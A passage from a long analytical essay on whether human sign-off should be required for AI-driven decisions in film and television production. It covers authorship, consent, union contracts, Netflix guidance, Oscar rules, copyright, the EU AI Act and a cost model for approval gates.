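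The same could happen with scripts, since human writers and producers made the films in which most doctors are men. A critic can argue that sign-off could make a company's scripts more biased, because a producer with the authority to overrule software can use it to act on a prejudice. A company can also measure a tool's bias and adjust the tool for every script at once, which is harder to do with forty producers.

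But removing the reviewer does not remove human bias, because people still write the prompts and choose the targets. Sign-off also leaves a record that a company can audit, whereas an executive who quietly ignores a script leaves none. Green suggests that agencies track overrides to check for racial disparities, and a studio could do the same. If a producer rejects 30% of scripts with a Black lead and 10% of the rest, the disparity will appear in the log, although somebody would still have to find out why. Still, a company cannot present sign-off as a cure for bias, because reviewers can be biased too.

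### Whether approval makes someone an author

The producer Kathleen Kennedy and Susan Ruskin, dean of the American Film Institute, have organised private meetings between filmmakers and technologists since November 2023. In 2026 the group published its first proposal, "Human Generative Workflows", in The Ankler's *First Look*. The proposal argues that the term "AI" covers too many things, and divides the uses of AI in final footage into three categories.

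Utility techniques include removing noise from a recording or a wire from a shot, tasks that usually have a correct answer. In a human generative workflow, artists control generative models in detail, for example by training a small model on their own drawings and painting over its mistakes. "Machine generative" material is a likeness, voice, performance or story that a model produces from prompts in place of human creative work. The group wants the industry to ask where in the process a production used AI, who used it and with how much control, instead of asking whether it used AI at all.

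Its main example is *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, a six-minute animated film that premiered at the Tribeca Festival in June 2026. Artists painted concept art by hand and trained models on it. Animators then supplied rough animation to guide the generated images. When a result was wrong, they painted over it, retrained the model and tried again. The proposal claims that people authored every frame, even though models generated them all.

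The proposal rests on the argument that a film has a human author only if people make its expressive choices, and that a model generating footage from a prompt alone determines too many of them. The proposal does not call for approval gates, but a supporter of sign-off could say that requiring approval is one way to keep people in control of those choices.

However, approving a scene is different from making it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) says that copyright can protect AI output only where a human author has determined enough of its expressive elements. Creative changes or arrangements can count, but prompts alone do not. According to Schwabe's *Copyright Office Releases Second AI Report*, some people had argued to the Office for "authorship by adoption", the idea that choosing one output from many shows enough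 judgement. The Office still concluded that prompts give too little control over the result. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* explains that repeated prompting does not change this, because effort alone does not earn copyright.

A producer who rejects 39 generated versions of a scene and approves the fortieth has used her judgement, but she may not be the scene's author. She would have a better claim to authorship if she had rewritten the dialogue or rearranged the shots.

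Film complicates this reply, because directors do much of their work by choosing. A director picks one take out of twelve without having acted in any of them, but by then she has usually rehearsed the actors, placed the camera and asked for changes between takes. A producer asked to sign off on a scene may be seeing it for the first time. The argument from authorship therefore gives a company a much stronger reason to have people shape a scene, and to record what they changed, than to collect a signature at the end.

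The proposal also overstates how settled authorship is. It labels the whole middle category copyrightable, even though, according to its own summary of the Copyright Office's position, each case needs separate analysis and protection covers only the human contributions. Few series could give every decision as much attention as *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, which had about 45 people for six minutes of film.

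### Consent, ownership and what a company cannot undo

Rai objected to Eros changing *Raanjhanaa*, a finished work, without the permission of the people who made it. He compared this to buying an artist's portrait, altering it and reselling it at a profit. His complaint was not about the use of AI itself, and he was using AI tools for the visual effects of his next film, *Tere Ishk Mein*, according to India Today NE. When Eros dismissed his objection, he asked the company to take his name off the new version. Dhanush said, "This is not the film I committed to 12 years ago". India Today NE's *'My clear objection'* reports that he also called for stricter regulation.

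Audiences associate a performance with the actor and a story with its director, even when someone else changed it later. An actor may lose work or respect because of what their character says in an altered scene. Supporters of required sign-off argue that anyone who risks this harm should be able to refuse the change, so a company should need permission from the people whose words or faces it alters.

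The strongest argument against required sign-off is ownership. Eros claims exclusive rights in *Raanjhanaa*, including its characters, dialogue and any sequel or remake. The Hindustan Times' *Aanand L Rai reacts to Eros' ₹84 crore lawsuit* reports that Eros later sued Rai for 84 crore rupees (840 million), alleging that he had used those rights to promote *Tere Ishk Mein*. Rai has dismissed the suit as nothing serious. A film has hundreds of contributors, and if each could veto any change, the owner might be unable to shorten it for television or dub it. The contributors also signed contracts and took payment, and investors relied on those contracts.

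This reply works well against a general veto but less well against one over a copied face or voice, because owning a film is not the same as owning an actor's identity. A new ending falls in between. An owner could keep the right to make one and still let the director remove his name, which would at least stop audiences from crediting him with it. "Human Generative Workflows" treats consent as a separate issue but suggests starting talks with machine-generated versions of actors, which it describes as the area where people are closest to agreement.

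Consent does not replace sign-off, because an actor who agrees to a copy of her voice has not judged whether the scene is good.

When Rai objected, Eros could still have stopped the new version. After release, a company can replace a file, but it cannot delete the copies viewers have shared or make viewers forget what they saw. If a change could do lasting harm to someone's reputation, a correction the following week comes too late, so the company should have someone approve the change before release instead of relying on monitoring afterward.

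Most of the software's choices, however, never reach the point where they can't be undone. Until the picture is locked, an editor can restore a trimmed line in a minute. The argument from irreversibility therefore supports a check before release, but not on every draft. It also supports one before shooting ends, while the crew can still film a scene that the software cut.

### Creative freedom and cost

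Producer Michael Shamberg argues in TheWrap's *Hollywood Needs AI* that studios, writers and directors lose vital time by focusing only on regulation. With generative tools, he writes, a director can see a scene immediately and change it in real time. He also says AI creators can make something like the folding city in *Inception* for ten dollars, though he gives no source for the price. But he supports clear guidelines to protect jobs and copyright, and wants the law to guarantee actors full pay for digital copies.

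His column points to the objection that required sign-off would discourage exploration. The main benefit of these tools is that a filmmaker can try many ideas quickly. She discards most of them, and the discarded ideas can't harm an audience. If she has to stop for approval each time, she will try fewer. Required checks would therefore make her miss good ideas without protecting anyone. The comedians who disliked filters on their first drafts made a similar complaint.

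One option is to require sign-off only when material enters the film, not during experiments. Nikki Tomaino, who studies AI governance in film and animation, suggests something like this in ACM SIGGRAPH's *Protecting Craft in the Age of AI* (2025). She treats all AI output as raw material that must pass through an artist's hands, and she wants artists to have a veto. Her "lightweight review gates" are meant to keep people accountable without delaying delivery, though she gives no figures on delays. She also warns that rushed review lowers quality and makes it less clear who is accountable.

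The boundary between an experiment and a final shot may be hard to enforce. According to the "Human Generative Workflows" proposal, the most consequential decisions come when a tool moves from exploration into the final pipeline, and people often make them quickly and informally. A temporary shot can end up in the film because everyone is used to it and nobody has time to replace it.

Required sign-off may also favour safe work. As with submitted scripts, wrong rejections are harder to discover than wrong acceptances, so an approver has a reason to refuse anything unusual. More approvers make this worse. If each has a 20% chance of rejecting an unusual scene, 80% of such scenes survive one approver, but only 33% survive five who judge independently and can each veto. The 20% is invented, and people with similar tastes would often reject the same scenes, so the real loss could be smaller.

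This is an argument against committees more than against sign-off, which needs only one named person. Removing the approver also may not produce bolder work, since language models tend to repeat familiar plots. Tomaino expects work to become derivative when studios use AI as a shortcut without clear rules. A director with sign-off could reject a scene for being too predictable.

Cost is a more serious problem for small productions. Every approval takes somebody's time. A studio can spread that expense over a whole slate of films, while a student with a laptop has nobody to ask and no money to hire anyone. A rule that applied equally to both would favour the studio. It would shut out the children at home on laptops whom Shamberg describes as the next generation of Hollywood directors.

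Sign-off requires a person with authority to refuse. On a small film that can be the filmmaker herself, at almost no cost, though she cannot afford independent review. Permission to copy someone's voice is a separate matter, and getting it may take only a message. If the person refuses or wants more money than she has, her small budget does not entitle her to use the voice.

Someone who works alone could argue that sign-off is pointless for her. Its purpose is to make sure that a person with authority decides, and she already has all the authority and watches every shot. But she may watch a shot without deciding on everything in it. If she asked only for a hospital corridor, the model may have made the porter Black and the surgeon white, and she may have kept the shot because the light was good. Still, approving the shot a second time would probably not make her notice the casting.

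### A solo filmmaker and a forty-episode series

Suppose a filmmaker makes a ten-minute short by herself. She writes the script, generates 400 clips, keeps 80, edits them and uploads the film. Now suppose a studio runs an agent over forty episodes of a hospital drama. The agent shortens scenes, revises lines and generates missing shots, making about 50 changes per episode, or about 2,000 in all.

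| Argument | Solo filmmaker | Studio |
|---|---|---|
| Someone must answer for the work | True, but her name is already on it | Survives, because dozens of people could blame each other |
| Authorship requires human choice | A reason to rework the clips, not to approve them formally | Survives for the main story choices |
| People are owed a say over their words and faces | Survives | Survives for faces and voices; ownership limits it elsewhere |
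| Some harms are permanent after release | Supports one careful viewing before she uploads | Survives |
| Review can legitimise a bad tool | Hardly applies | Survives |
| The reviewer takes the blame | Survives if the tool's developer shifts blame to her | Survives |
| Reviewers are biased too | Hardly applies, because there is no separate reviewer | Survives in part; the studio can audit rejections |
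| Checks interrupt exploration | Survives | Weak, because the episodes are nearly finished |
| Committees favour safe work | Does not apply | Survives if several people have a veto |
| Small productions cannot afford reviewers | Survives against outside review | Fails |
| A sole author already decides | Mostly survives | Fails |

For the solo filmmaker, the objections to required sign-off are stronger than the arguments for it on nearly everything that concerns only her own work. She has no reason to build approval gates into her editing, and a law requiring them would achieve little. The case for sign-off is stronger when other people's interests are involved. If the surgeon in her film speaks with her neighbour's voice, she needs the neighbour's permission, however small the production. She also needs a gate if she lets an agent publish the film, because she might otherwise never watch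 the final version.

Elish's argument would apply if the company selling a video generator made a user tick a box accepting responsibility for everything the generator produces. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes this pattern, in which putting a human in the loop shifts liability to users while developers disclaim the harm. If the generator gives a background character the face of a real person the user has never seen, the tick shows only that she wanted to use the software. It would be unfair to blame her, because she had no way to recognise the face.

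The studio's case is harder because the strongest arguments on both sides apply. Writers, editors, producers and a software company are all involved, so someone must be able to answer for the agent's work. But if the studio makes one coordinator approve all 2,000 changes, it creates the situation that Green and Elish warn about. It can advertise the series as human-approved, and it has someone to blame when an episode goes wrong. At three minutes each, the approvals would take 100 hours. The studio could easily pay for that time, but the coordinator would still have no power to change the tool or the schedule.

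The studio could meet most of these objections by assigning decisions to the people who control them. The head writer can decide whether the nurse leaves, because she knows the story and can write another version. The actor can decide about the copy of her voice. For the hundreds of small trims, the executive who chose the agent could sign a statement that the studio has tested it and that its error rate is acceptable. If the trims turn out badly, the person on record will be someone who could have tested the agent further, slowed the schedule or refused to use it.

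## What contracts, studios and laws already require

American film and television contracts already settle some of these decisions. For example, the actor who plays the nurse can refuse to let the producer copy her voice. The head writer has no similar right to stop software from cutting the nurse's farewell, and the director can only expect the producer to ask for an opinion first.

Three unions negotiated these terms with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the major studios and streaming services. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents screenwriters, SAG-AFTRA represents actors, and the Directors Guild of America (DGA) represents directors. In 2026 each union agreed to a four-year contract instead of the usual three-year one. The writers' contract began on 2 May and the other two on 1 July. The contracts bind only the companies that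 sign them, so they usually don't cover someone who makes a short film alone at home.

### Writers

The WGA won its first rules on generative AI in 2023, after a strike of almost five months. *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers' Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023) reprints the rules, Article 72 of the WGA's contract, in full. Under Article 72, software is not a writer, so nothing it writes counts as "literary material", the contract's term for scripts, stories and similar work. This mainly affects pay and credit. If a producer gives a writer a generated screenplay to rewrite, he must pay her at least the minimum for a full screenplay, plus an additional sum, instead of the lower rate for a rewrite. The generated screenplay also doesn't count as source material when the credits are decided.

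The contract requires the producer to tell the writer that software produced the screenplay. This duty applies only when the company gives her generated text that nobody has published or used before and instructs her to base her own writing on it. The WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide for members, makes the duty sound broader by applying it to any material that contains AI-generated text.

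The difference between the guild's guide and the contract could matter for notes. Suppose an executive uses a language model to generate a comment that the nurse's farewell slows down an episode of the hospital drama, then forwards it to the head writer. According to the guild's guide, he must tell her that software wrote it. But he could argue that, under the contract's wording, a comment on her script is not the basis for a new one. He might win, because the WGA says the contract's language controls if it differs from the guild's summary of the 2026 deal.

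Under the other condition, these protections don't cover generated material a company has already published. *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023), from a Harvard law journal's website, points out a weakness in this condition. The contract forbids companies to publish such material in order to evade the rule. But a studio that released a generated story online for some other reason could later give it to a writer, who wouldn't have these protections and might find it hard to prove why the studio released it.

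The only approval Article 72 requires is the company's consent before a writer uses generative AI on a script. The company may refuse, for instance because generated passages could weaken its copyright. The article doesn't specify who at the company must answer, or require the answer to be in writing. Because the consent concerns only the use of AI, the article doesn't require anyone to check what the software wrote.

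Writers can also refuse to use a text generator, because a company can't make it a condition of employment. The company can still require them to use software that checks for plagiarism.

The new AI term in the 2026 contract, WGA's *2026 MBA MOA* (2026), requires a company to notify the guild in writing if it licenses members' scripts to train a generative AI system. The duty applies only when the company receives payment, the licensee is an unaffiliated business, and the system is commercial and open to the public. The guild can then request a meeting, where the two sides may discuss payment for writers. The company does not have to notify individual writers, and the clause gives nobody a right to block the licence. A studio that trained a private model on its own scripts would not have to give this notice, though the guild could ask about the model at the twice-yearly meetings the contract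 already provided for.

The contract's section on generative AI neither requires studios to credit AI-assisted writing nor restricts the use of generated material without the writer's consent. The section amends only the paragraph on meetings and licences, and the WGA's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* lists no other AI changes. The Folio (2026), a news site, reported in April that the deal included both rules, but it also wrongly gives the length of the 2023 strike as six weeks, so it is not a reliable source for the terms.

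A 2026 rule that doesn't mention AI may be more useful for sign-off. It requires studios to tell feature film producers that only the person named in the writer's contract can request rewrites or accept a draft. The WGA says the rule is meant to stop producers from asking for unpaid work. But if a producer forwards a list of changes from a language model, the writer can use the rule to ask whether the named executive wants them. The executive might say yes without reading the list closely, but someone with authority would still have to ask for the rewrite.

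Article 72 covers little of what happens before a company hires a writer. Its definition of generative AI excludes software that performs "operational and analytical functions", which seems to include software that forecasts revenue from a script. A coverage tool built on a language model is harder to classify because it writes text. But that text goes to an executive, and the disclosure duty covers only text that a company gives to a writer.

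Article 72 also doesn't clearly cover software that removes material, such as an agent that deletes the nurse's farewell from a draft and writes nothing in its place. In its summary of the 2023 deal, the guild said that AI can't "write or rewrite literary material", but the article provides only that generated text does not count as such material.

### Directors

The DGA summarises its new AI terms as "footage is footage", meaning that a director has the same rights over a shot whether it came from a camera or a computer. The union's announcement of the deal described this as "Director's control over AI-generated footage" (DGA, 2026), but the control is limited. The director is in charge of the scheduled shooting and the director's cut. After that, the company must tell the director when and where each post-production operation will take place and allow them to attend and comment, but whoever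 holds final cut can overrule those comments.

Suppose the producer of the hospital drama notices during editing that there is no shot of the nurse reacting to her patient's death, and wants an agent to generate one. The DGA says directors must get the chance to direct additional scenes and retakes. If generated footage counts as footage, the producer should probably offer this shot to the director, who could choose the framing and ask for a different expression. The producer could still leave the shot out of the final cut.

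The duty to consult directors before using generative AI on creative elements is older. It already appears in the DGA's (2023) summary of the 2023 contract, which also mentions other employees covered by the contract. The duty applies even if no generated material reaches the screen, so it probably covers an agent that uses a language model to choose which scenes to cut. According to the summary, companies must also assign members' duties to a person, and generative AI is not a person. A studio therefore couldn't make an agent the director of an episode, but it could let the agent propose every cut and ask the director's opinion of each one.

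The rule on stunts shows how much weaker consultation is than consent. Suppose the agent suggests two changes to an episode before shooting. In the first, the nurse leaves the hospital by climbing down a burning stairwell instead of walking out of the front door. This adds a stunt, so the producer needs the director's consent. In the second, she leaves by the front door, but only after betraying her best friend. This changes the story far more, yet the producer only has to consult the director.

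Under the 2026 deal, studios negotiating a director's employment must disclose whether and how they will use AI, according to TheWrap. A director who dislikes the plan can turn the job down, which gives them more leverage than being consulted later. But the studio may not know yet that an editor will want to use an AI agent eight months later.

The contract also offers some protection after the director's cut by letting the director monitor later versions. When the company sends a later completed cut to the studio, network or streaming service, it must also send it to the director. If an agent has removed the nurse's farewell, the director can find out by watching that cut, at about the same time as the studio.

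### Performers

Actors have the strongest rights of the three groups. A producer needs an actor's consent to use a digital replica of her in scenes or dialogue she did not perform, apart from minor changes. SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101*, which explains the 2023 terms, says the producer must give her a "reasonably specific description" of the intended use. If the replica comes from her work on the production, the consent must be conspicuous in the paperwork, and she must sign or initial it separately.

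This process resembles sign-off, but the actor approves a description of the scene and may not see the scene itself until it airs. A description such as "The nurse says goodbye to her patient" could fit a tender scene or a humiliating one.

Under the contract, a producer can't get an actor's blanket consent to use her replica in every future film. He must request consent for another project before using the replica there, not when he first hires her. The exception is a set of films that he has already identified, such as a trilogy, if he employs her on all of them. Her consent can remain valid after her death. If she dies without giving it, the producer must ask her estate, whoever else controls the rights to her likeness, or the union.

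The right to refuse is weakest when an actor is looking for work. *A.I. Consent* (2024), a SAG-AFTRA bulletin for members, says a producer can decline to hire someone who won't agree to a replica. The union argues that producers already did this, and that actors now at least learn about the scan in advance. An established star can probably negotiate, but a newcomer with a two-line part may have to choose between accepting the scan and losing the job.

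Software can now build a replica of an actor from ordinary footage, without a scan. The 2026 contract clarifies that such a replica has the same protection as a scanned one, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). Producers also need a business reason to request a scan, although they don't have to give it unless asked. If they transfer a replica to another company, they usually remain responsible for how that company uses it, unless the union approves the transfer and the new owner accepts the same duties.

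Another change narrows the meaning of "scripted". Producers can alter a performance without new consent if the result stays within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded". Under the old wording, a producer could have rewritten the nurse's scene after the shoot so that she apologised to the surgeon, then used the new script to justify generating the apology. Now a script counts only if the actor received it by the last day she performed the scene.

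Producers can still make many alterations without asking. The exceptions in *Digital Replicas 101* include changes for noise, timing, continuity, ratings and "an adjustment in dialogue or narration". The union says these exceptions let producers fix problems after the shoot. Removing a swear word for a family audience would fit that description. Removing "not" from "I'm not sorry" is also a short edit, but it reverses what the nurse says. The guide does not distinguish between the two edits.

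Another exception lets producers adjust an actor's voice or movements when necessary to sell the film in a particular market. The Chinese edit of *Together*, which gave a man a woman's face, seems to go well beyond an adjustment, but the exception could cover a milder edit.

An exception in the 2023 contract let a producer use a replica of an actor's voice to dub her performance into another language without asking her. A new rule requires her consent, but only for productions that begin principal photography on or after 1 July 2027. For a film shot in May 2027, a producer could still use the exception in 2029.

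#### Synthetic performers

A synthetic performer does not copy a particular actor, so no individual can give or refuse consent. Instead, a producer who wants to use one must notify SAG-AFTRA and bargain over it, as the 2023 contract already required. In 2026 producers also agreed that they do not intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film or series. Bargaining now follows a strict schedule, and the union can take a violation to arbitration and seek damages above what an actor would have earned.

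People familiar with the talks told TheWrap that the contract does not define "significant additional value". It does require the producer to show that a synthetic performer adds value compared with both a live actor and a digital replica. So a producer could not justify a synthetic performer just by arguing that a fall down a lift shaft is too dangerous for an actor, because a replica of that actor could do it, and she would have consented and been paid. A producer who only wants to save money also seems to have a weak case, because the value has to benefit the production, but an arbitrator might disagree.

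SAG-AFTRA had been expected to ask for something simpler, a payment into a fund of the amount an actor would have earned. People called it the "Tilly Tax" after Tilly Norwood, a synthetic performer. Two studio sources told TheWrap that the AMPTP would not accept it because synthetic performers were still hypothetical for the studios. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month and believes that the delay and uncertainty will discourage producers. That could work for a leading role in a film with a fixed shooting date, but a company that plans to generate the whole film might start a month earlier.

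The rule does not apply to some synthetic faces, because the definition covers only synthetic performers that give the clear impression of being real performers and are not voiced by a human. If a company generates the face and body of a surgeon character but hires an actor to speak the lines, the character does not meet the definition, although SAG-AFTRA would presumably still represent the voice actor.

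The rule also assumes that somebody decided to use a synthetic performer. When a user asks a video generator for a hospital corridor, it may add a porter nobody requested. It is arguable whether the porter has a "role" as the contract uses the word, but the producer can't notify the union about him until someone spots him.

### Netflix and the Academy

Netflix comes closest to a general approval rule. Its guidance for production partners dates from August 2025 and asks them to tell their Netflix contact about any planned use of generative AI. TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production* quotes five principles that decide what happens next:

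- The output does not copy material that somebody else owns.
- The tool does not store production data or train on it.
- The tool runs in a secure business environment where possible.
- The generated material is temporary and not part of the final deliverables.
- The tool does not replace or generate performances, or other union work, without consent.

If the partner can confirm all five, informing Netflix may be enough. If not, the partner must ask for guidance, and Netflix may require written approval. Some uses always need written approval, including final deliverables, an actor's likeness, personal data and other people's intellectual property. The same applies to main characters, important visual elements and fictional settings central to the story. Netflix's example is a second killer doll for *Squid Game*. Cartoon Brew adds that even a generated prop or piece of background art needs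 approval if it appears in the finished work.

The principle about temporary material requires approval when a test shot becomes part of the film. A designer can generate fifty hospital corridors for a mood board after telling Netflix, but needs written approval before one of them appears behind the nurse on screen. The rule depends on someone noticing when temporary material enters the film. Copyright lawyer Mark Lezama makes the broader point in Knobbe Martens' *Mark Lezama Discusses Netflix’s AI Content Policy with World Trademark Review* that the guidance will work only if partners comply.

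The guidance also affects script coverage, because partners may not enter unreleased Netflix scripts into a generative AI tool without explicit approval. This rule has a different purpose, which is to keep scripts from leaking. The passages that TV Technology quotes don't require a person to read the scripts that a tool scores badly once Netflix has approved it.

Netflix's guidelines have a heading for "ethics and representation". According to Cineuropa's *Netflix unveils guidelines for the use of generative AI in content production*, it covers misleading material, such as fake news footage, and the replacement of union workers. Neither Cineuropa's account nor TV Technology's longer quotations mention stereotypes or the range of characters. A partner could therefore get approval for a generated main character, such as a male surgeon, without anyone asking whether the studio already has many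 like him.

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences regulates AI use through Oscar eligibility rather than approval. Its *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026) applies to films released during 2026. A screenplay must be human-authored to compete for a writing award. An acting nomination requires a credited role "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent". The Academy can also ask for more information on how a film used generative AI and who its human authors were.

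These rules apply when a company submits a film, usually long after anyone can change how it was made. A company that wants to compete should therefore record who wrote each draft during the writing. The announcement does not specify how much help from a model a screenplay can contain and still count as human-authored. The penalty is limited, because a film that breaks the rules can still play in cinemas.

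The Academy also has a representation rule for Best Picture, which is older than its AI rules. A film must meet two of four inclusion standards, only one of which concerns the characters and story. The others cover areas such as the crew, training and marketing, so a film with stereotyped characters could qualify by meeting two of those.

### Copyright

US copyright law does not require anyone to approve a generated scene, but a company that cannot identify a human author may be unable to stop others from copying it. The Copyright Office does not accept prompts alone as authorship. Whoever registers a film has a duty to disclose any generated material beyond a trivial amount, and the Office expects them to claim only what people contributed.

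In 2023 the Copyright Office decided that Kris Kashtanova owned the copyright in the text of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* and in the arrangement of its words and pictures, but not in the individual pictures, which the image generator Midjourney had made. By the same logic, a company could own an edited episode of the hospital drama without owning every generated shot in it. Someone else could then reuse a generated corridor shot but not copy the whole episode.

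Courts have since confirmed that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with his software listed as its only author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled against him, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The ruling has little bearing on most films, because Thaler had told the Copyright Office that no person made the picture. The court did not decide how much a person must contribute when working with a model.

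Jason Allen says he used at least 624 prompts to make an image with Midjourney. In 2023, the Copyright Office refused to register the image unless he gave up his claim to the generated parts, and he sued the following year. His claim to authorship is stronger than that of a producer who approves a finished scene, because he kept asking for changes, but the office still did not accept that his prompts made him the author.

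### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act can apply to an American studio if people in the EU use what its software produces. Two of the Act's articles are relevant, and they work very differently.

Article 14 requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Developers must design these systems so that the person overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias (which the article names explicitly), disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements resemble the conditions for effective oversight that the post-production coordinator with 300 trims could not meet.

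However, the list of high-risk uses covers areas such as policing, education, credit and employment. It does not include scoring a script, shortening an episode or generating a scene, so tools for those tasks would not need human oversight. Casting software, such as a tool that filters audition tapes, might need it because the list includes systems for recruiting people and evaluating candidates.

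Even for high-risk systems, Article 14 generally requires that a person be able to intervene, not that they approve each decision. The exception is software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. In most cases, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers reserved this approval requirement for a use where a mistake could lead to a wrongful arrest.

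Article 14 was due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July postponed this to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

The transparency rules in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, although the amendments gave developers of generators already on the market a few extra months to add machine-readable marks to their output. A company that uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose it. The Act defines a deepfake as generated or altered images, sound or video that resemble existing people, places, objects or events and would falsely seem authentic. A copy of the actor's voice could meet this definition, but a fantasy castle probably would not.

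The duty is lighter for works that are evidently artistic or fictional. The company only has to disclose that the work contains such material, and may do so in a way that doesn't spoil it for the audience. For the hospital drama, a notice in the credits might be enough, though it might not tell viewers where the series used AI. The series would not have to flash a warning whenever the nurse speaks with a copied voice.

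Article 50 also has an exemption for human review, but it covers only generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest. A news publisher doesn't have to label such an article if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The exemption doesn't cover deepfakes in films, so a producer who approves every altered frame must still disclose them.

### Decisions that the rules miss

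Most of these rules apply when software produces something, such as a screenplay, a face or a shot. They apply much less when software rejects or removes something. A script ranked 480th out of 500 contains no generated material, and cutting the nurse's farewell adds none. The main exception is the directors' right to consultation, which covers any use of generative AI in connection with creative elements. That right doesn't help a writer whose script nobody read, because no director has been hired at that stage.

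The rules also apply to one script, performance or film at a time, and none requires a portfolio audit of a company's generated scripts. The table assumes an American production with union members, made for Netflix and shown in Europe. Without Netflix, the requirements in the third column don't apply unless another company has similar rules.

| Decision by the software | Union contracts | Netflix's guidance | Copyright and EU law | What remains uncovered |
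|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks submitted scripts | Nothing specific | Approval to upload an unreleased Netflix script | Nothing specific | Nobody has to read the scripts it ranks low |
| Softens a scene that a writer requested | The company consents to the writer's use of AI | Disclosure of the planned use | No copyright in purely generated passages | Nobody has to tell the writer what changed |
| Makes most surgeons men across many scripts | Nothing | Approval of a generated main character, one at a time | Nothing | Nobody has to count |
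| Writes a draft for a writer to revise | Disclosure to the writer | Disclosure; approval if it enters the final work | Disclosure when registering the film | No writer has to approve the draft first |
| Cuts a scene after filming | Consultation with the director, if the tool uses generative AI | Disclosure, if the tool uses generative AI | Nothing | Nobody has to approve the particular cut |
| Generates a shot for the finished film | Consultation with the director | Written approval | Disclosure at registration; disclosure to viewers if it is a deepfake | Outside Netflix, no named person has to approve it |
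| Gives an actor new lines in a copied voice | The actor's consent, with exceptions for adjustments | Written approval and the actor's consent | Disclosure to viewers if it is a deepfake | The actor may approve only a description |
| Dubs an actor with a copy of her voice | The actor's consent, if shooting begins on or after 1 July 2027 | Written approval and the actor's consent | Disclosure to viewers if it is a deepfake | Before that date, the union contract requires no consent |
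| Puts a synthetic performer in a human role | Notice to the union and bargaining | Written approval | Disclosure to viewers if it is a deepfake | The union can seek damages but has no veto |
| Filters actors for a part | Nothing specific on ranking | Approval to enter actors' personal data | Human oversight from 2 December 2027, if the tool counts as high-risk | Nobody has to approve each rejection |

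## Choosing which decisions need sign-off

Contracts and laws settle who decides about an actor's copied voice, but they leave most other decisions to the company. The company can usually compare the costs and savings of an approval gate, but a few decisions should go to a person regardless of the result.

### Decisions that belong to someone

A producer should not calculate whether it is worth asking an actor before copying her voice, because her refusal settles the matter.

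The same applies when software changes a performance after the shoot. According to the trade magazine Broadcast, Netflix tells producers to be cautious with changes to a performance's "emotional tone, delivery, or intent", including changes that make an actor's lips match new audio. Cineuropa reports that significant alterations require documented consent. It can be hard to decide which alterations are significant, but one workable test is whether the change affects what the character says, feels or does. By this test, turning the nurse's tears into a smile during her farewell would be significant, but removing a cough would not.

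A television writer usually can't stop a producer from cutting her scene, but she has a strong claim to decide whether her name goes on pages she did not write. If the company credits her with twenty AI-generated pages, audiences and future employers will judge her by them. The company may also claim copyright in text that has no human author. Before the credits are final, the writer should confirm which parts are hers, and someone at the company should approve the credit on that basis.

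### A rule for the other decisions

For everything else, a gate is worth having if it saves more than it costs. The calculation needs seven quantities:

- p is the chance that the software's choice contains a fault.
- d is the chance that the reviewer catches a fault.
- L is the loss if the fault is released.
- R is the cost of fixing the fault now.
- c is the cost of the review, including any delay.
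- f is the false-alarm rate, the chance that the reviewer rejects faultless work.
- W is the cost of rejecting faultless work.

Without a gate, the average loss per decision is p × L. With a gate, the company always pays c. It also pays R for the faults the reviewer catches, L for those she misses, and W when she rejects good work. The average cost is then:

c + p × d × R + p × (1 − d) × L + (1 − p) × f × W

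The gate pays when this is less than p × L, which simplifies to:

p × d × (L − R) > c + (1 − p) × f × W

Consider a generated poster on the wall behind the nurse, using invented numbers. Suppose 2% of such posters contain a fault, such as a real company's logo, and the art director catches 60% of the faults. A released fault costs $5,000, and fixing one at review costs $200. Each review costs $40, and the art director wrongly rejects 5% of good posters, at $100 each. The left side is 0.02 × 0.6 × $4,800, or $57.60. The right side is $40 plus 0.98 × 0.05 × $100, or $44.90. Requiring sign-off therefore saves the company an average of $12.70 per poster.

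If the art director catches only 30% of the faults, the left side falls to $28.80 and the gate loses $16.10 per poster. She has to catch at least 47% for the gate to break even. In Anthropic's test of permission requests, people refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and at that rate the left side would be about $13.

Manufacturers have used a simpler version of this rule for decades. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Baudin, 2017) explains a rule that the quality expert W. Edwards Deming proposed in 1986. A factory should inspect every piece if the share of defective pieces is higher than the cost of inspecting one piece divided by the cost of accepting a defective one, and otherwise inspect none. For the poster, $40 divided by $5,000 is 0.8%, so a 2% fault rate would easily justify inspection. But Deming's rule doesn't account for inspectors who miss faults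 or reject good pieces. With the art director's 60% hit rate and the other costs included, the break-even fault rate rises to about 1.6%, and at a 30% hit rate it is 3.1%.

The closest published match is a rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements, from Lonkar (2026), *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*. Review is worthwhile if the chance that the software is right is below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the chance that an error remains after review. For the poster, r and c/L are both 0.8%, so review is worthwhile if the software is right less than 98.4% of the time. At 98%, the poster narrowly meets that condition. The rule leaves out the cost of fixing a fault and has no separate term for the cost of rejecting good work. It is theoretical, and Lonkar did not test it on real reviewers.

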